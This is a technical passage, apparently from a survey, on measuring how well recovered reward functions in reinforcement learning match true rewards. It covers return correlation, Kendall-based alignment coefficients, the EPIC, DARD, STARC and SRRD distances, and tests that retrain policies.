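Researchers can also correlate the rewards at individual steps rather than the returns of whole trajectories, and the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. A set of 100 trajectories of 1,000 steps each provides 100,000 pairs of rewards but only 100 pairs of returns.

Suppose a hopper's true reward is its forward speed, which rises and falls with every hop. In trajectory A the speed alternates between 0 and 10, and in trajectory B between 1 and 11. The recovered reward alternates between 1 and 11 in A and between 0 and 10 in B. Across individual steps, the correlation r between the true and recovered rewards is 0.98, because they rise and fall together. But over 1,000 steps, the true returns are 5,000 for A and 6,000 for B, while the recovered returns are 6,000 for A and 5,000 for B. The correlation between the returns is -1, and the recovered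 reward ranks the slower trajectory higher.

Over a trajectory of 1,000 steps, an error of 1 at every step adds up to 1,000. Unrelated errors with a standard deviation of 5 per step partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only about 158. The random errors lower the correlation over steps more, even though the consistent error does more harm to the ranking of trajectories.

The opposite can happen when the recovered reward is given at a different moment. Suppose the true reward is 1 when the ball lands on the table, while the recovered reward is 1 when the paddle strikes the ball at an angle and speed that will make it land. The undiscounted returns are identical, but r over the steps is slightly negative because the two rewards are never 1 at the same step. Likewise, in the corridor with a shaped reward, the correlation over the two steps was -1 even though every return had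 changed by the same amount.

Correlating returns is usually the better test of whether a reward describes the goal, because a policy's task is to maximise its return. Gleave and colleagues call this *episode return correlation*. They included it as a baseline because earlier researchers had judged learned rewards by plotting one set of returns against another.

### Start states, end states and episode length

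Correlating returns doesn't always remove the effect of shaping. Over T steps, shaping with a potential Φ adds

γ^T Φ(s_T) - Φ(s_0)

to the return, where s_0 is the start state and s_T the end state. If both are the same for every trajectory, the addition is a constant and r does not change. In a task that goes on for ever with γ below 1, only the start state has to be fixed.

Suppose instead that the ball comes from the left in half the test trajectories and from the right in the rest. On each side, a miss has a true return of 0 and a successful shot 1. The recovered reward is the true one, shaped with a potential of 10 for a ball from the right and 0 for a ball from the left. The recovered returns are then 0 and 1 on the left, and -10 and -9 on the right. The correlation over all four pairs of returns is 0.10, although the recovered reward always favours the same behaviour as the true one.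 Calculating r separately for each start state gives 1.

Gleave and colleagues found this effect in a task where a program starts at a random position on a line and moves towards the centre. One reward was 1 near the centre and 0 elsewhere, and the other was a shaped version of it. The distance between their returns was 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.37, even though the two rewards are equivalent.

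They also argue that when start states vary, shaping can push the correlation between any two rewards to 1 or to -1. Their argument needs a small correction. It shapes both rewards with the same potential, which adds the same large numbers to both sets of returns and can only push the correlation towards 1. Pushing it towards -1 requires opposite potentials for the two rewards.

End states raise a similar problem when a time limit stops the trajectory. Without discounting, the potential of the end state counts in full, but with γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps it is multiplied by γ^T, about 0.00004, and hardly matters. Researchers also need to discount the returns by the same γ as the shaping. If the shaping uses γ = 0.99 and they add up the rewards without discounting, the potentials of the intermediate states no longer cancel. Each step leaves -0.01 times the potential of the state it reaches,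 which adds up to -10 times the average potential over 1,000 steps. This average differs between trajectories, so it can change r even when all of them start and end in the same state.

A shift can also change r when trajectories differ in length, because longer ones collect the constant more often. Suppose three trajectories reach a goal in 10, 50 and 100 steps and have true returns of 9, 5 and 1. Adding 0.1 per step changes the returns to 10, 10 and 11, and their correlation with the true returns is -0.87. The negative r is correct, because the shifted reward ranks the slowest trajectory first. In the pendulum and hopper tests, every run lasted 1,000 steps, so a shift could not change r.

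### Comparing rankings

Pearson correlation measures how closely the returns follow a straight line, but sometimes only their order matters or is known. If the true returns are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the recovered returns are 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the order matches exactly but r is only 0.76. *Spearman's correlation* replaces each return with its rank before calculating r, so it is 1 here. *Kendall's tau* compares trajectories two at a time and counts how often the two rewards put them in the same order.

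Muslimani and colleagues based their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

(P - Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied in return but not in the person's ranking, and Y is the number tied in the person's ranking but not in return. The coefficient is 1 if the rankings agree completely and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. With no ties, a coefficient of 0.67 means the rankings agree on five out of six pairs.

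The coefficient needs only a ranking of the trajectories, so researchers can use it when they don't have the true reward values that Pearson correlation requires. For example, a table-tennis player who can't give a stroke a numerical score can still say which of two recordings is better. In simulation, researchers can use the true reward to rank the trajectories.

Shifting the reward or scaling it by a positive constant does not change the coefficient when tasks never end or when trajectories have a fixed length. For tasks that never end, Muslimani and colleagues also prove that shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the two trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of start states. If the two distributions differ, some shaping potential will reverse the pair's order. The requirement of matching start distributions is easier to meet than the condition for Pearson correlation,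 because it applies to one pair at a time. When balls come from the left and the right, we can leave out the pairs that combine the two.

Comparing pairs also makes it easy to separate errors within strategies from errors between them. For the six push and topspin trajectories with the bonus of 100, the coefficient over all pairs is 0.45. The six pairs within a strategy are all in the right order, so their coefficient is 1. Of the nine pairs that contain one push and one topspin trajectory, three are in the right order, three are in the wrong order and three have equal true returns. Their coefficient is 0, as it would be if the recovered reward gave no information about which of two trajectories with different strategies is better.

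People can rank only a limited number of trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 rewards for a small grid world on subsets of various sizes, then compared the scores with those from 1,200 trajectories. The average agreement, again measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.83 for subsets of 12 trajectories, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. They describe 12 trajectories as sufficient for reliable estimates in this task, but a tau of 0.83 means that roughly 8% of the pairs of rewards change order. A subset of 12 may therefore be enough to reject a bad reward but not to choose between two good ones.

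### How researchers used the coefficient in 2026

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to set the eight weights of a Lunar Lander reward so that the reward matched an expert's choices between pairs of video clips. Everyone could see each clip's return, and six also saw the coefficient after every change. Policies trained on those six practitioners' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, and the reported p-value of 0.042 is one-tailed, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

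They also turned the coefficient into a loss for training a reward. The coefficient can't be used directly because a small change to the reward usually leaves every pair in the same order, which gives the program no direction in which to improve. Their loss replaces each right or wrong order with a smooth function, tanh(αd), where d is the preferred trajectory's return minus the other's and α is a positive constant. With α = 1, a difference of 0.5 counts as 0.46. Doubling the reward raises this to 0.76 without changing any ranking, so the smooth version, unlike the coefficient, depends on scale. On Lunar Lander, rewards trained this way led to successful landings 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual loss, but the difference was not statistically significant.

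Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, used the coefficient as their main test. They compared their method, which learns a reward from preferences between imagined trajectories, with asking a language model to write the reward directly. The test used 500 trajectories with the same start state, taken from different stages of training on the true reward. For a simulated diabetes patient, with the emphasis on reducing health risks and a realistic written description of the goal, their method scored 0.85 and direct prompting scored 0.27.

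A language model supplied the preferences in that experiment. In another, the preferences came from the true reward, and the test was less independent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they used the 500 trajectories only for evaluation. But they needed a substitute for the true reward to label imagined trajectories, and they fitted it to the true ranking of those same 500 trajectories. The training labels therefore contained information from the test set.

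Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, used the coefficient alongside policy training to evaluate rewards learned from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". They collected ratings from eight people, who often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns under the simulator's own reward. A reward that perfectly reproduced one person's ratings would then have a coefficient below 1 against the simulator's reward.

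### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking doesn't show how much better one trajectory is than another. Kharyal and colleagues count a reward as correct if it gives every trajectory in a higher class a higher return than every trajectory in a lower one. By this standard, a reward that gives a bad, a neutral and a good trajectory returns of 1, 2 and 3 is as correct as one that gives them 1, 2 and 300. They prove that, with error-free ratings, their loss accepts every reward that meets this standard and no others.

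The sizes of the returns matter when a policy has to take risks. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues' 2025 paper, a car gets a return of 10 for a safe journey, 0 for staying parked and -50 for a crash. Most people would choose this order, so the coefficient for the three trajectories is 1. A driver who crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driving above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked, so the coefficient for the four options falls to 0.67.

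The extra comparison limits what value a crash can have. If a safe journey is worth 10 and staying parked is worth 0, someone who refuses a journey with a 10% risk of a crash must value the crash at less than -90. Muslimani and colleagues define the coefficient for probability distributions over trajectories as well as for single trajectories, so a test can include risky options like this one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ranked only single trajectories, which cannot show that a crash value of -50 is too mild.

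Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prefer the coefficient to policy training partly because it accounts for every trajectory, not just the highest-ranked ones. But it gives every pair the same weight. Five hundred trajectories form 124,750 pairs, and in only 1,225 of them are both trajectories among the best 50. A reward that ranked those 50 in reverse order and everything else correctly would still have a coefficient of 0.98, even though it would rank the fiftieth-best trajectory first.

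## Reward distances that also ignore shaping

A robot can stay where it is or move between two states, A and B, and it earns 1 for every step that ends in B. The discount factor γ is 0.5, and the best policy is to go to B and stay there. Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) - Φ(state) to each reward, can disguise this goal. With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = -4, the rewards become:

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
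|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | -1 |
| B to A | 0 | 4 |
| B to B | 1 | 3 |

Starting from B, staying for ever has a shaped return of 6, leaving and coming straight back has 5, and leaving for good has 4. The true returns are 2, 1 and 0, so the order is the same. Leaving B earns 4 in shaped reward, but a robot that leaves gives up 3 per step and loses 1 when it comes back. The Pearson correlation between the two reward columns is still -0.24, which would lead a researcher to reject a good reward.

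Correlating returns avoids this mistake only if every test trajectory starts in the same state. Removing the shaping from both rewards before comparing them works more generally.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues do this with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It begins with *canonicalisation*, which rewrites each reward in a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', A, S')] - E[R(s, A, S')] - γE[R(S, A, S')]

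The capital letters stand for random draws. S and S' come independently from one distribution over states, and A comes from a distribution over actions. The terms work as follows:

- R(s, a, s') is the original reward. Shaping adds γΦ(s') - Φ(s) to it.
- E[R(s', A, S')] is the average reward for a step that starts in s'. Shaping lowers this average by Φ(s'), so multiplying it by γ cancels the γΦ(s') in the original reward.
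- E[R(s, A, S')] is the average reward for a step that starts in s. Subtracting it cancels the -Φ(s).
- E[R(S, A, S')] is the average over all steps. Subtracting γ times this average removes any constant shift, along with the average potentials that the other two averages bring in.

In the two-state example, suppose we sample states and actions uniformly. The shaped reward averages -0.5 for steps from A, 3.5 for steps from B and 1.5 overall. The canonicalised reward for the step from A to B is therefore

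-1 + 0.5 × 3.5 - (-0.5) - 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.5

The values for the four steps are -0.5, 0.5, -0.5 and 0.5. The true reward averages 0.5 from either state, so canonicalisation subtracts 0.5 from it and gives the same four values.

EPIC then computes the Pearson distance between the two canonicalised rewards over a coverage distribution of transitions. Here the distance is 0, but without canonicalisation it would be 0.79. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71.

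If a reward depends only on the state that a step leads to, the canonicalisation formula reduces to R(s') minus its average. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this to simplify the calculation of EPIC. A reward that depends only on the state at the start of the step reduces to the same expression multiplied by γ. For two such rewards, EPIC is the Pearson distance between their values in individual states.

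### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on *regret*, the true return that someone loses by using the best policy for the wrong reward. If D is the EPIC distance between the true reward R and the learned one, then

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 - γ)

‖R‖ measures the typical size of the true reward. K allows for transitions with low coverage probability. It must be large enough that, for every transition, K times the coverage probability is at least the probability that either reward's best policy makes that transition at any given time. If one of these policies makes a transition with zero coverage probability, no finite K exists and the theorem does not apply.

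The limit is very loose. In the two-state example, uniform sampling gives each step a probability of 0.25, while the best policy repeats the step from B to B with certainty, so K is 4. If ‖R‖ is the root mean square of the true reward, 0.71, a distance of 0.1 limits the regret to about 9, but no policy can lose more than 2 in this task. The theorem is informative here only when the distance is below about 0.02, which requires a correlation above 0.999 between the canonicalised rewards.

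A large distance does not imply a large regret either. If every action leads to a random state, all policies have the same expected return, so even a completely wrong reward causes no regret. Gleave and colleagues also describe two rewards for a small grid, with an EPIC distance of 0.27, that lead to the same best policy when moves are reliable but to different ones when the robot may slip over a cliff. Such a distance is useful to someone who plans to use the reward under new conditions, but misleading otherwise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) describes this as a limitation. One method's EPIC result in that paper differed greatly from those of other methods, a difference the paper attributes to different rewards having similar best policies.

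### EPIC compared with two other distances

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with the distance based on episode returns and with a third measure, the *nearest-equivalent-reward distance*. The third measure finds the shaping and scaling that bring one reward as close as possible to the other, then averages the remaining differences. It divides this average by the same quantity for a reward of zero, so the distance should lie between 0 and 1.

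On the task of moving to the centre of a line, EPIC gave a distance below 0.001 between two equivalent rewards, while the return-based distance was 0.56 and the nearest-equivalent distance was 0.58. The search for the nearest equivalent took 31 hours for one set of comparisons. EPIC and the return-based distance took less than two hours, and a rougher version of EPIC took 17 seconds.

They then measured the distance from the true reward to each of the five maze rewards, including Mirage, the one with a false goal. The transitions came from a random policy, an expert policy or a mixture of both.

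| Reward | EPIC: random | EPIC: expert | EPIC: mixture | Nearest: random | Nearest: expert | Nearest: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.039 | <0.001 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.009 | 1.333 | 0.010 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | 0.817 | 2.706 | 0.488 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | 1.067 | 2.040 | 1.039 |
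| Mirage | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.597 |

EPIC ranked the four learned rewards in the same order whichever policy supplied the transitions, and each reward's distance varied by less than a factor of two. The nearest-equivalent distance reached 2.706, above its theoretical maximum of 1, so the search must have failed badly. The correlations between returns showed that the return-based distance also depended heavily on the policy.

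EPIC did not detect Mirage's false goal when the transitions came from only one policy. But with the mixture, Mirage's distance was 0.397, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.68 between canonicalised rewards. The corresponding correlation between returns was 0.945, so the false goal was much easier to detect with EPIC. Because EPIC's result depends on the transitions used, Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions.

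In these tests, rewards with a low EPIC distance also trained better policies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found no such link when it compared successive versions of rewards with a reference reward on robot-arm and simulated locomotion tasks. The Spearman correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark rank was -0.08 on the arm tasks and 0.08 on the locomotion tasks, although it ranged from -0.4 to 0.4 on individual tasks. All the transitions came from competent policies, the narrow coverage that Gleave and colleagues advise against. Whatever the coverage, a reward can also lead to success on a benchmark without resembling the reference reward.

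### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC's averages combine every starting state with every next state. For table tennis, this includes computing the reward for a paddle that jumps from one end of the table to the other between two video frames. A formula can be evaluated for such a jump, but a neural network's output is arbitrary there because it was trained only on real strokes.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which changes how EPIC chooses the next states:

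C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', A, S'')] - E[R(s, A, S')] - γE[R(S', A, S'')]

S' is now a state that the robot could reach from s in one step, and S'' is one it could reach from s' in one step. The shaping still cancels, and the two middle averages use only possible steps. The last average can still include impossible steps, because a state the robot can reach from s' may not be reachable from S', but these jumps are much shorter than EPIC's.

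Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, a program has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target. One hand-written reward was equivalent to the true reward on possible transitions and was noise on impossible ones. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, measured on transitions from random actions, and the returns under the true reward of policies trained on each reward.

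| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on impossible steps | 0.642 | 0.000 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

On Bouncing Balls, the noisy reward trained a good policy, but its EPIC distance was almost as high as that of an unrelated reward. When Wulfe and colleagues included impossible steps in the regression's training data, the regression's EPIC distance fell from 0.690 to 0.014, which confirms that errors on impossible steps had caused the high distance. The test put EPIC at an unusual disadvantage, though, because they had deliberately given the networks for Bouncing Balls an input that becomes unreliable on impossible steps.

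Reacher is a fairer test. On it, EPIC put the reward learned from comparisons slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned by regression, although the policy trained on the comparison reward earned 60% less. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances, 0.050 and 0.064, were so close that they gave little idea of how much worse the comparison reward was.

DARD needs a model of how the environment works, which can be learned from data, and it assumes that the environment will stay much the same. More importantly here, DARD works badly when all the steps available at any one moment have similar rewards. If a reward depends only on the next state, DARD's formula reduces to R(s') minus the average reward over the states the robot could have reached instead. In a pendulum simulation with short time steps, those states are nearly identical.

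Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 10 over the whole test set but only 0.1 among the states within reach of any one position. A learned reward with random errors of size 1 would have an ordinary correlation of 0.995 with the true reward. DARD's subtraction would lower the correlation to about 0.1, because almost everything left would be error. Studies of splitting methods have used rewards that vary this way, such as minus the pendulum's angle or minus the kettle's distance from the burner.

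### Limits on regret from above and below

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, worked out what a distance needs if it is to limit regret in both directions. A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distance takes three steps:

1. It canonicalises both rewards with a linear function that removes shaping and also any differences between outcomes that leave the average reward of each action unchanged.
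2. It divides each result by its size, which removes the scale.
3. It measures the distance between the two.

Their simplest canonicalisation is called Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

C(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') + γV(S')] - V(s)

S' is a possible next state after action a, and V(s) is the return that a fixed policy, such as acting at random, would earn from state s under the reward R. The result is the action's advantage under that policy. In the two-state example, acting at random has a value of 1 in both states under the true reward. Under the shaped reward, its value is 1 in A and 5 in B, so the step from A to B becomes -1 + 0.5 × 5 - 1 = 0.5, the same as with EPIC.

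VAL averages over outcomes, so it treats more rewards as equivalent than EPIC does. It gives the same canonical form to the two rewards for a stroke that lands 80% of the time, even though one of them is higher for a miss than for a landing. EPIC and DARD count these two rewards as different.

Call the difference between the highest and lowest true return of any policy the *range*. Now suppose someone switches from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. Skalse and colleagues prove that the largest true loss this could cause satisfies

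L × range × d ≤ worst loss ≤ U × range × d

where d is the STARC distance, and L and U are positive constants for the environment. The distance is therefore zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Any other distance with limits of both kinds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. The proof assumes finite numbers of states and actions. And without the values of L and U, a distance of 0.1 does not translate into a percentage of lost return.

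EPIC has no upper limit of this form. Suppose a player can land the ball or miss at will, and the wind then blows from the north or south at random. The true reward adds 10 for a north wind, subtracts 10 for a south wind, adds 0.1 for landing the ball and subtracts 0.1 for missing. The learned reward treats the wind the same but reverses the signs for landing and missing, so it ranks every policy backwards. If all four combinations are equally common, the correlation is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is 0.01. DARD gives the same distance. VAL averages out the wind, which the player can't influence, so under VAL the two rewards are exact opposites.

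This is consistent with the theorem of Gleave and colleagues. Their upper bound on regret grows with the size of the reward, which here comes almost entirely from the wind. The bound is therefore at least 1.6 per step, while the largest possible regret is 0.2 per step.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that some pairs of rewards have an EPIC distance above zero even though they rank all policies identically in every environment. They add that the proofs for EPIC partly depend on using the same distribution for canonicalisation and for the final comparison, but the original definition allows two different distributions.

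Their main criticism of DARD is that nobody has proved a regret bound for it. They also give an example with three states in a loop, where actions have no effect and two rewards differ only on impossible transitions. DARD gives a positive distance between the two rewards, even though they always give the same returns. The example matters less in practice because it also compares the rewards on impossible transitions, whereas Wulfe and colleagues took their transitions from real trajectories.

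Skalse and colleagues compared 223 reward distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards, in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, to see which correlated best with regret. With the same measures of size and distance for all three, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL. Summing absolute differences instead of squared ones raised VAL's correlation to 0.873. Another combination of measures had a much larger effect, reducing the correlation for EPIC's canonicalisation to 0.052.

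VAL is harder to calculate in a continuous environment, because a neural network has to estimate V. On Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when it should have been 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. These estimates rank the rewards in the right order, but the values are of little use on their own.

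Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate adds up absolute errors, which can only increase the distance. That does not explain why the distance for the negative reward was below the correct value of 2. Independent errors in the two estimates of V would explain both results, because they would move the correlation towards zero and every distance towards 1.41.

A STARC distance also applies to only one environment at a time. For Fu and colleagues' robot, which moves from a central position to A or B, the STARC distance between the original reward and the shaped one is zero. If someone swaps where the two actions lead, the researcher has to recalculate the distance with the new dynamics to detect the difference between the rewards. The EPIC distance is above zero from the start, because its calculation includes transitions that the original environment doesn't allow.

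### Rewards known only from samples

Sometimes researchers have a log of transitions and their rewards but no function that gives the reward for other transitions. A grid of 100 squares has 10,000 pairs of squares, but a robot that moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400 different transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that, with only such a log, EPIC and DARD have to estimate their averages from incomplete data.

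A single missing transition can make the EPIC distance between equivalent rewards far from zero. Suppose the log for the two-state robot contains no step from B to A, and the program treats the missing reward as zero. The true reward's canonical values for the other three steps are still -0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, but the shaped reward's become 0, 0 and 2. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is now 0.5, and averaging only over the steps in the log reduces it only to 0.40.

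Nyanhongo and colleagues propose the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD). It starts with averages over steps that are likely to be in the log, then adds four terms to cancel the shaping that these averages leave behind:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S1) - R(s, A, S2) - γR(S3, A, S4) + γ²R(S1, A, S5) - γR(S2, A, S6) + γR(S3, A, S6) - γ²R(S4, A, S5)]

S1 contains states that follow s', and S2 contains states that follow s. S3 contains all the starting states in the log, and S4 contains the states that follow them. S5 and S6 contain states that follow those in S1 and S2, respectively. Only the last two terms need combinations that the log is likely to lack, and the log will usually contain some of them.

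They prove upper limits on the shaping that remains, relative to the size of the canonicalised reward. If M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward, the limits are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The theorem defines size as Z times the number of terms, and SRRD's limit is lower than DARD's only because SRRD has eight terms and DARD has four. The absolute amount of remaining shaping has the same limit for both, 8M/3, compared with 4M for EPIC.

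The experiments are better evidence. On 20-by-20 versions of a grid world and Bouncing Balls, Nyanhongo and colleagues used sampled transitions to compare a reward with a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was always zero. SRRD approached zero with the fewest transitions, followed by DARD and then EPIC. When the program could move only to neighbouring squares, the log covered less than 10% of all transitions, however long it was, and EPIC did almost as badly as comparing the rewards without canonicalisation.

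They also used the distances to identify which of several agents a reward came from, by finding the most similar rewards whose agents were known. SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of 28 combinations of task and type of reward. But on rewards that AIRL had recovered from StarCraft II games, DARD identified 78.1% correctly, SRRD 77.0% and plain correlation 75.1%. A high score in this test means that rewards from the same agent resemble each other, but they may still be far from what the agent wants.

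SRRD and DARD are slower than EPIC. With 1,000 transitions to compare and 100 samples for each average, EPIC needs on the order of 100,000 reward evaluations and the other two need 10 million. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that STARC's value functions require a repeated calculation that can take about as much computation as training a policy, which these distances are supposed to avoid.

### Measuring a split reward

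The studies of MSRD, FLAIR, DROID and REPRESENT do not appear to report any of these distances. The nearest example is *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose method learns a separate reward for each type of behaviour. On Reacher, the true reward depends on the distance from the fingertip to the target and not on how the arm bends, so each separate reward was far from the true reward in EPIC distance. Taking the highest of the separate rewards at each point brought the result closer. The paper connects this with Chen and colleagues' division into task and strategy, but its method has no distinct task reward and takes a maximum instead of adding two parts. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) uses EPIC during training to control how far apart the learned rewards are, not to test a split between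 task and strategy.

A test of a split reward in simulation would measure the distance from the recovered task reward to the true one, and from each recovered combined reward to its true counterpart. Canonicalisation is linear for all the distances above, so

C(R0 + a_i S_i) = C(R0) + a_i C(S_i)

With 20 strategies, a researcher needs to canonicalise only the task reward and the 20 strategy-only rewards, and can get the combined rewards by addition. The researcher can also use the canonicalised parts in the regression that checks whether strategy has leaked into the task reward.

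Normalisation isn't linear, so the distance for the combined reward is not the sum of the distances for the task and strategy rewards. As with correlation, both parts can match their true counterparts perfectly while an error in their relative size makes the combined reward wrong. The combined distance can also be 0 when both parts are wrong, so the task reward needs its own test.

The distances ignore some leaks but not others. If the task reward absorbs a shaping term and the strategy-only rewards cancel it, canonicalisation removes the term from both. The median that made circling a loop seem worthwhile was not a shaping term, so it would increase the distance. A habit that all the demonstrators share would also increase it, provided the true task reward gives no credit for that habit.

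EPIC's canonicalisation would probably add little for MSRD's pendulum. The true reward depends only on the state and the recovered one probably does too, so the EPIC distance would be the Pearson distance between rewards in individual states. That distance would still be worth reporting alongside the correlation of 0.998 between returns, because the two measures can give different results. Canonicalisation matters more for rewards that depend on actions, such as those DROID recovers from its estimates of total reward. But DROID's rewards on transitions outside its recordings would be unreliable, and V would be hard to estimate without a simulator.

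All of these tests need a known true reward, so *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) recommends reward distances for datasets that include one. Gleave and colleagues suggest that, without a true reward, researchers could compare rewards learned by different methods or from different data, because a result that several methods produce is more likely to be right. For a split reward, researchers could compare the task rewards learned from two groups of players. A small distance would show that the result is reproducible, but both task rewards could still include the same short backswing.

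## Testing a recovered reward by training a policy on it

The most direct test of a recovered reward is to freeze it, train a new policy on it from a random start, and score that policy's behaviour with the true reward. Gleave and colleagues call this the *rollout method* and trace it to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. With correlations and reward distances, the researcher chooses which behaviour to compare, whereas in this test the training algorithm searches for whatever behaviour has the highest recovered return.

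### Good rewards that fail and bad rewards that pass

Training can fail even on a perfect reward. If landing the ball earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a robot that never lands the ball by chance has nothing to learn from. Gleave and colleagues trained nine policies on each of their maze rewards. In the maze with the moved wall, policies trained on the true reward had an average true return of -6.59, worse than the -5.04 for policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons. No policy can beat the best policy for the true reward, so this gap must come from imperfect training or chance.

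When a policy trained on the recovered reward fails, two checks help show whether the reward or the training is the problem. The first is to train a policy on the true reward with the same algorithm, as Fu and colleagues did for the disabled ant, to see how well the algorithm can do. The second is to compare the failed policy's return under the recovered reward with that of a known good trajectory. If the policy's return is higher, the reward is wrong, and if it is lower, the algorithm failed to find behaviour that the reward favours.

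A wrong reward can also pass this test. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, the true reward ranks A over B over C, and the recovered reward ranks A over C over B. Suppose a table-tennis player likes topspin but cares more about landing the ball. Let A be a topspin shot that lands, B a push that lands and C a topspin shot that misses. The recovered reward overvalues topspin, so it ranks C above B. A robot that can play topspin well will learn A under either reward and get a perfect score. But if its wrist weakens until every topspin shot misses, a robot trained on the recovered reward will keep playing topspin and missing, although the player would prefer a push.

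A single round of training shows only which outcome has the highest reward. A researcher could recover the whole ranking by repeatedly removing the best outcome and retraining, but with ten possible outcomes this would take nine rounds. The ranking still wouldn't show how much better one outcome is than the next.

### Changing the environment

Changing the dynamics makes the test stricter. It can remove the best option, as the weak wrist does, and it can also expose shaping. If action a in state s always leads to the state T(s, a), a reward that depends on the state and action can contain hidden shaping:

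r(s) + γΦ(T(s, a)) - Φ(s)

If the action later leads somewhere else, the reward still includes the old destination's potential. This is why the robot that moved to A or B from a central position kept choosing B after someone swapped where its two actions led. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that gives the right policy under all possible dynamics must also depend only on the state.

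Their 2017 transfer experiments tested this in practice. Besides the maze and the ant, they used small random environments and replaced all the transition probabilities after learning the reward. Training on the state-only reward still produced the best policy, but training on the reward that could depend on the action produced one only slightly better than random. On the disabled ant, a policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, while an imitation policy that was almost optimal on the intact ant scored -59.

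Gleave and colleagues had less success with AIRL on the same maze task. The table gives average true returns, where values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, original maze | New policy, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | -5.2 | -6.6 |
| Regression | – | -5.5 | -6.3 |
| Comparisons | – | -5.6 | -5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | -5.4 | -27.3 | -22.7 |
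| AIRL, state and action | -5.1 | -30.7 | -29.0 |
| Mirage | – | -30.4 | -29.1 |

The test easily exposed Mirage, the reward with a false goal, even though its returns correlated at 0.945 or higher with the true returns on every set of trajectories. AIRL's state-only reward failed in the altered maze, where Fu and colleagues had found it to work. It also failed in the original maze, so the moved wall cannot be the whole explanation. Differences in implementation may explain the conflicting results, but a state-only reward evidently does not guarantee success.

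### Training from scratch

Both versions of AIRL produced good policies while they were learning the reward, but new policies trained on the finished rewards did badly in the same maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the transitions AIRL's own policy made, but not for those of a policy starting from scratch. A policy trained alongside a reward, as in FLAIR's simulated tests, can therefore score well even when the reward is faulty.

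McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the problem in rewards learned from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. They called the policy that supplies the clips the *sampler* and a new policy trained on the finished reward the *relearner*. On the half-cheetah task, they varied the sampler's training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward. The relearners performed worse when the sampler had trained for longer, even though the longer training improved the sampler itself.

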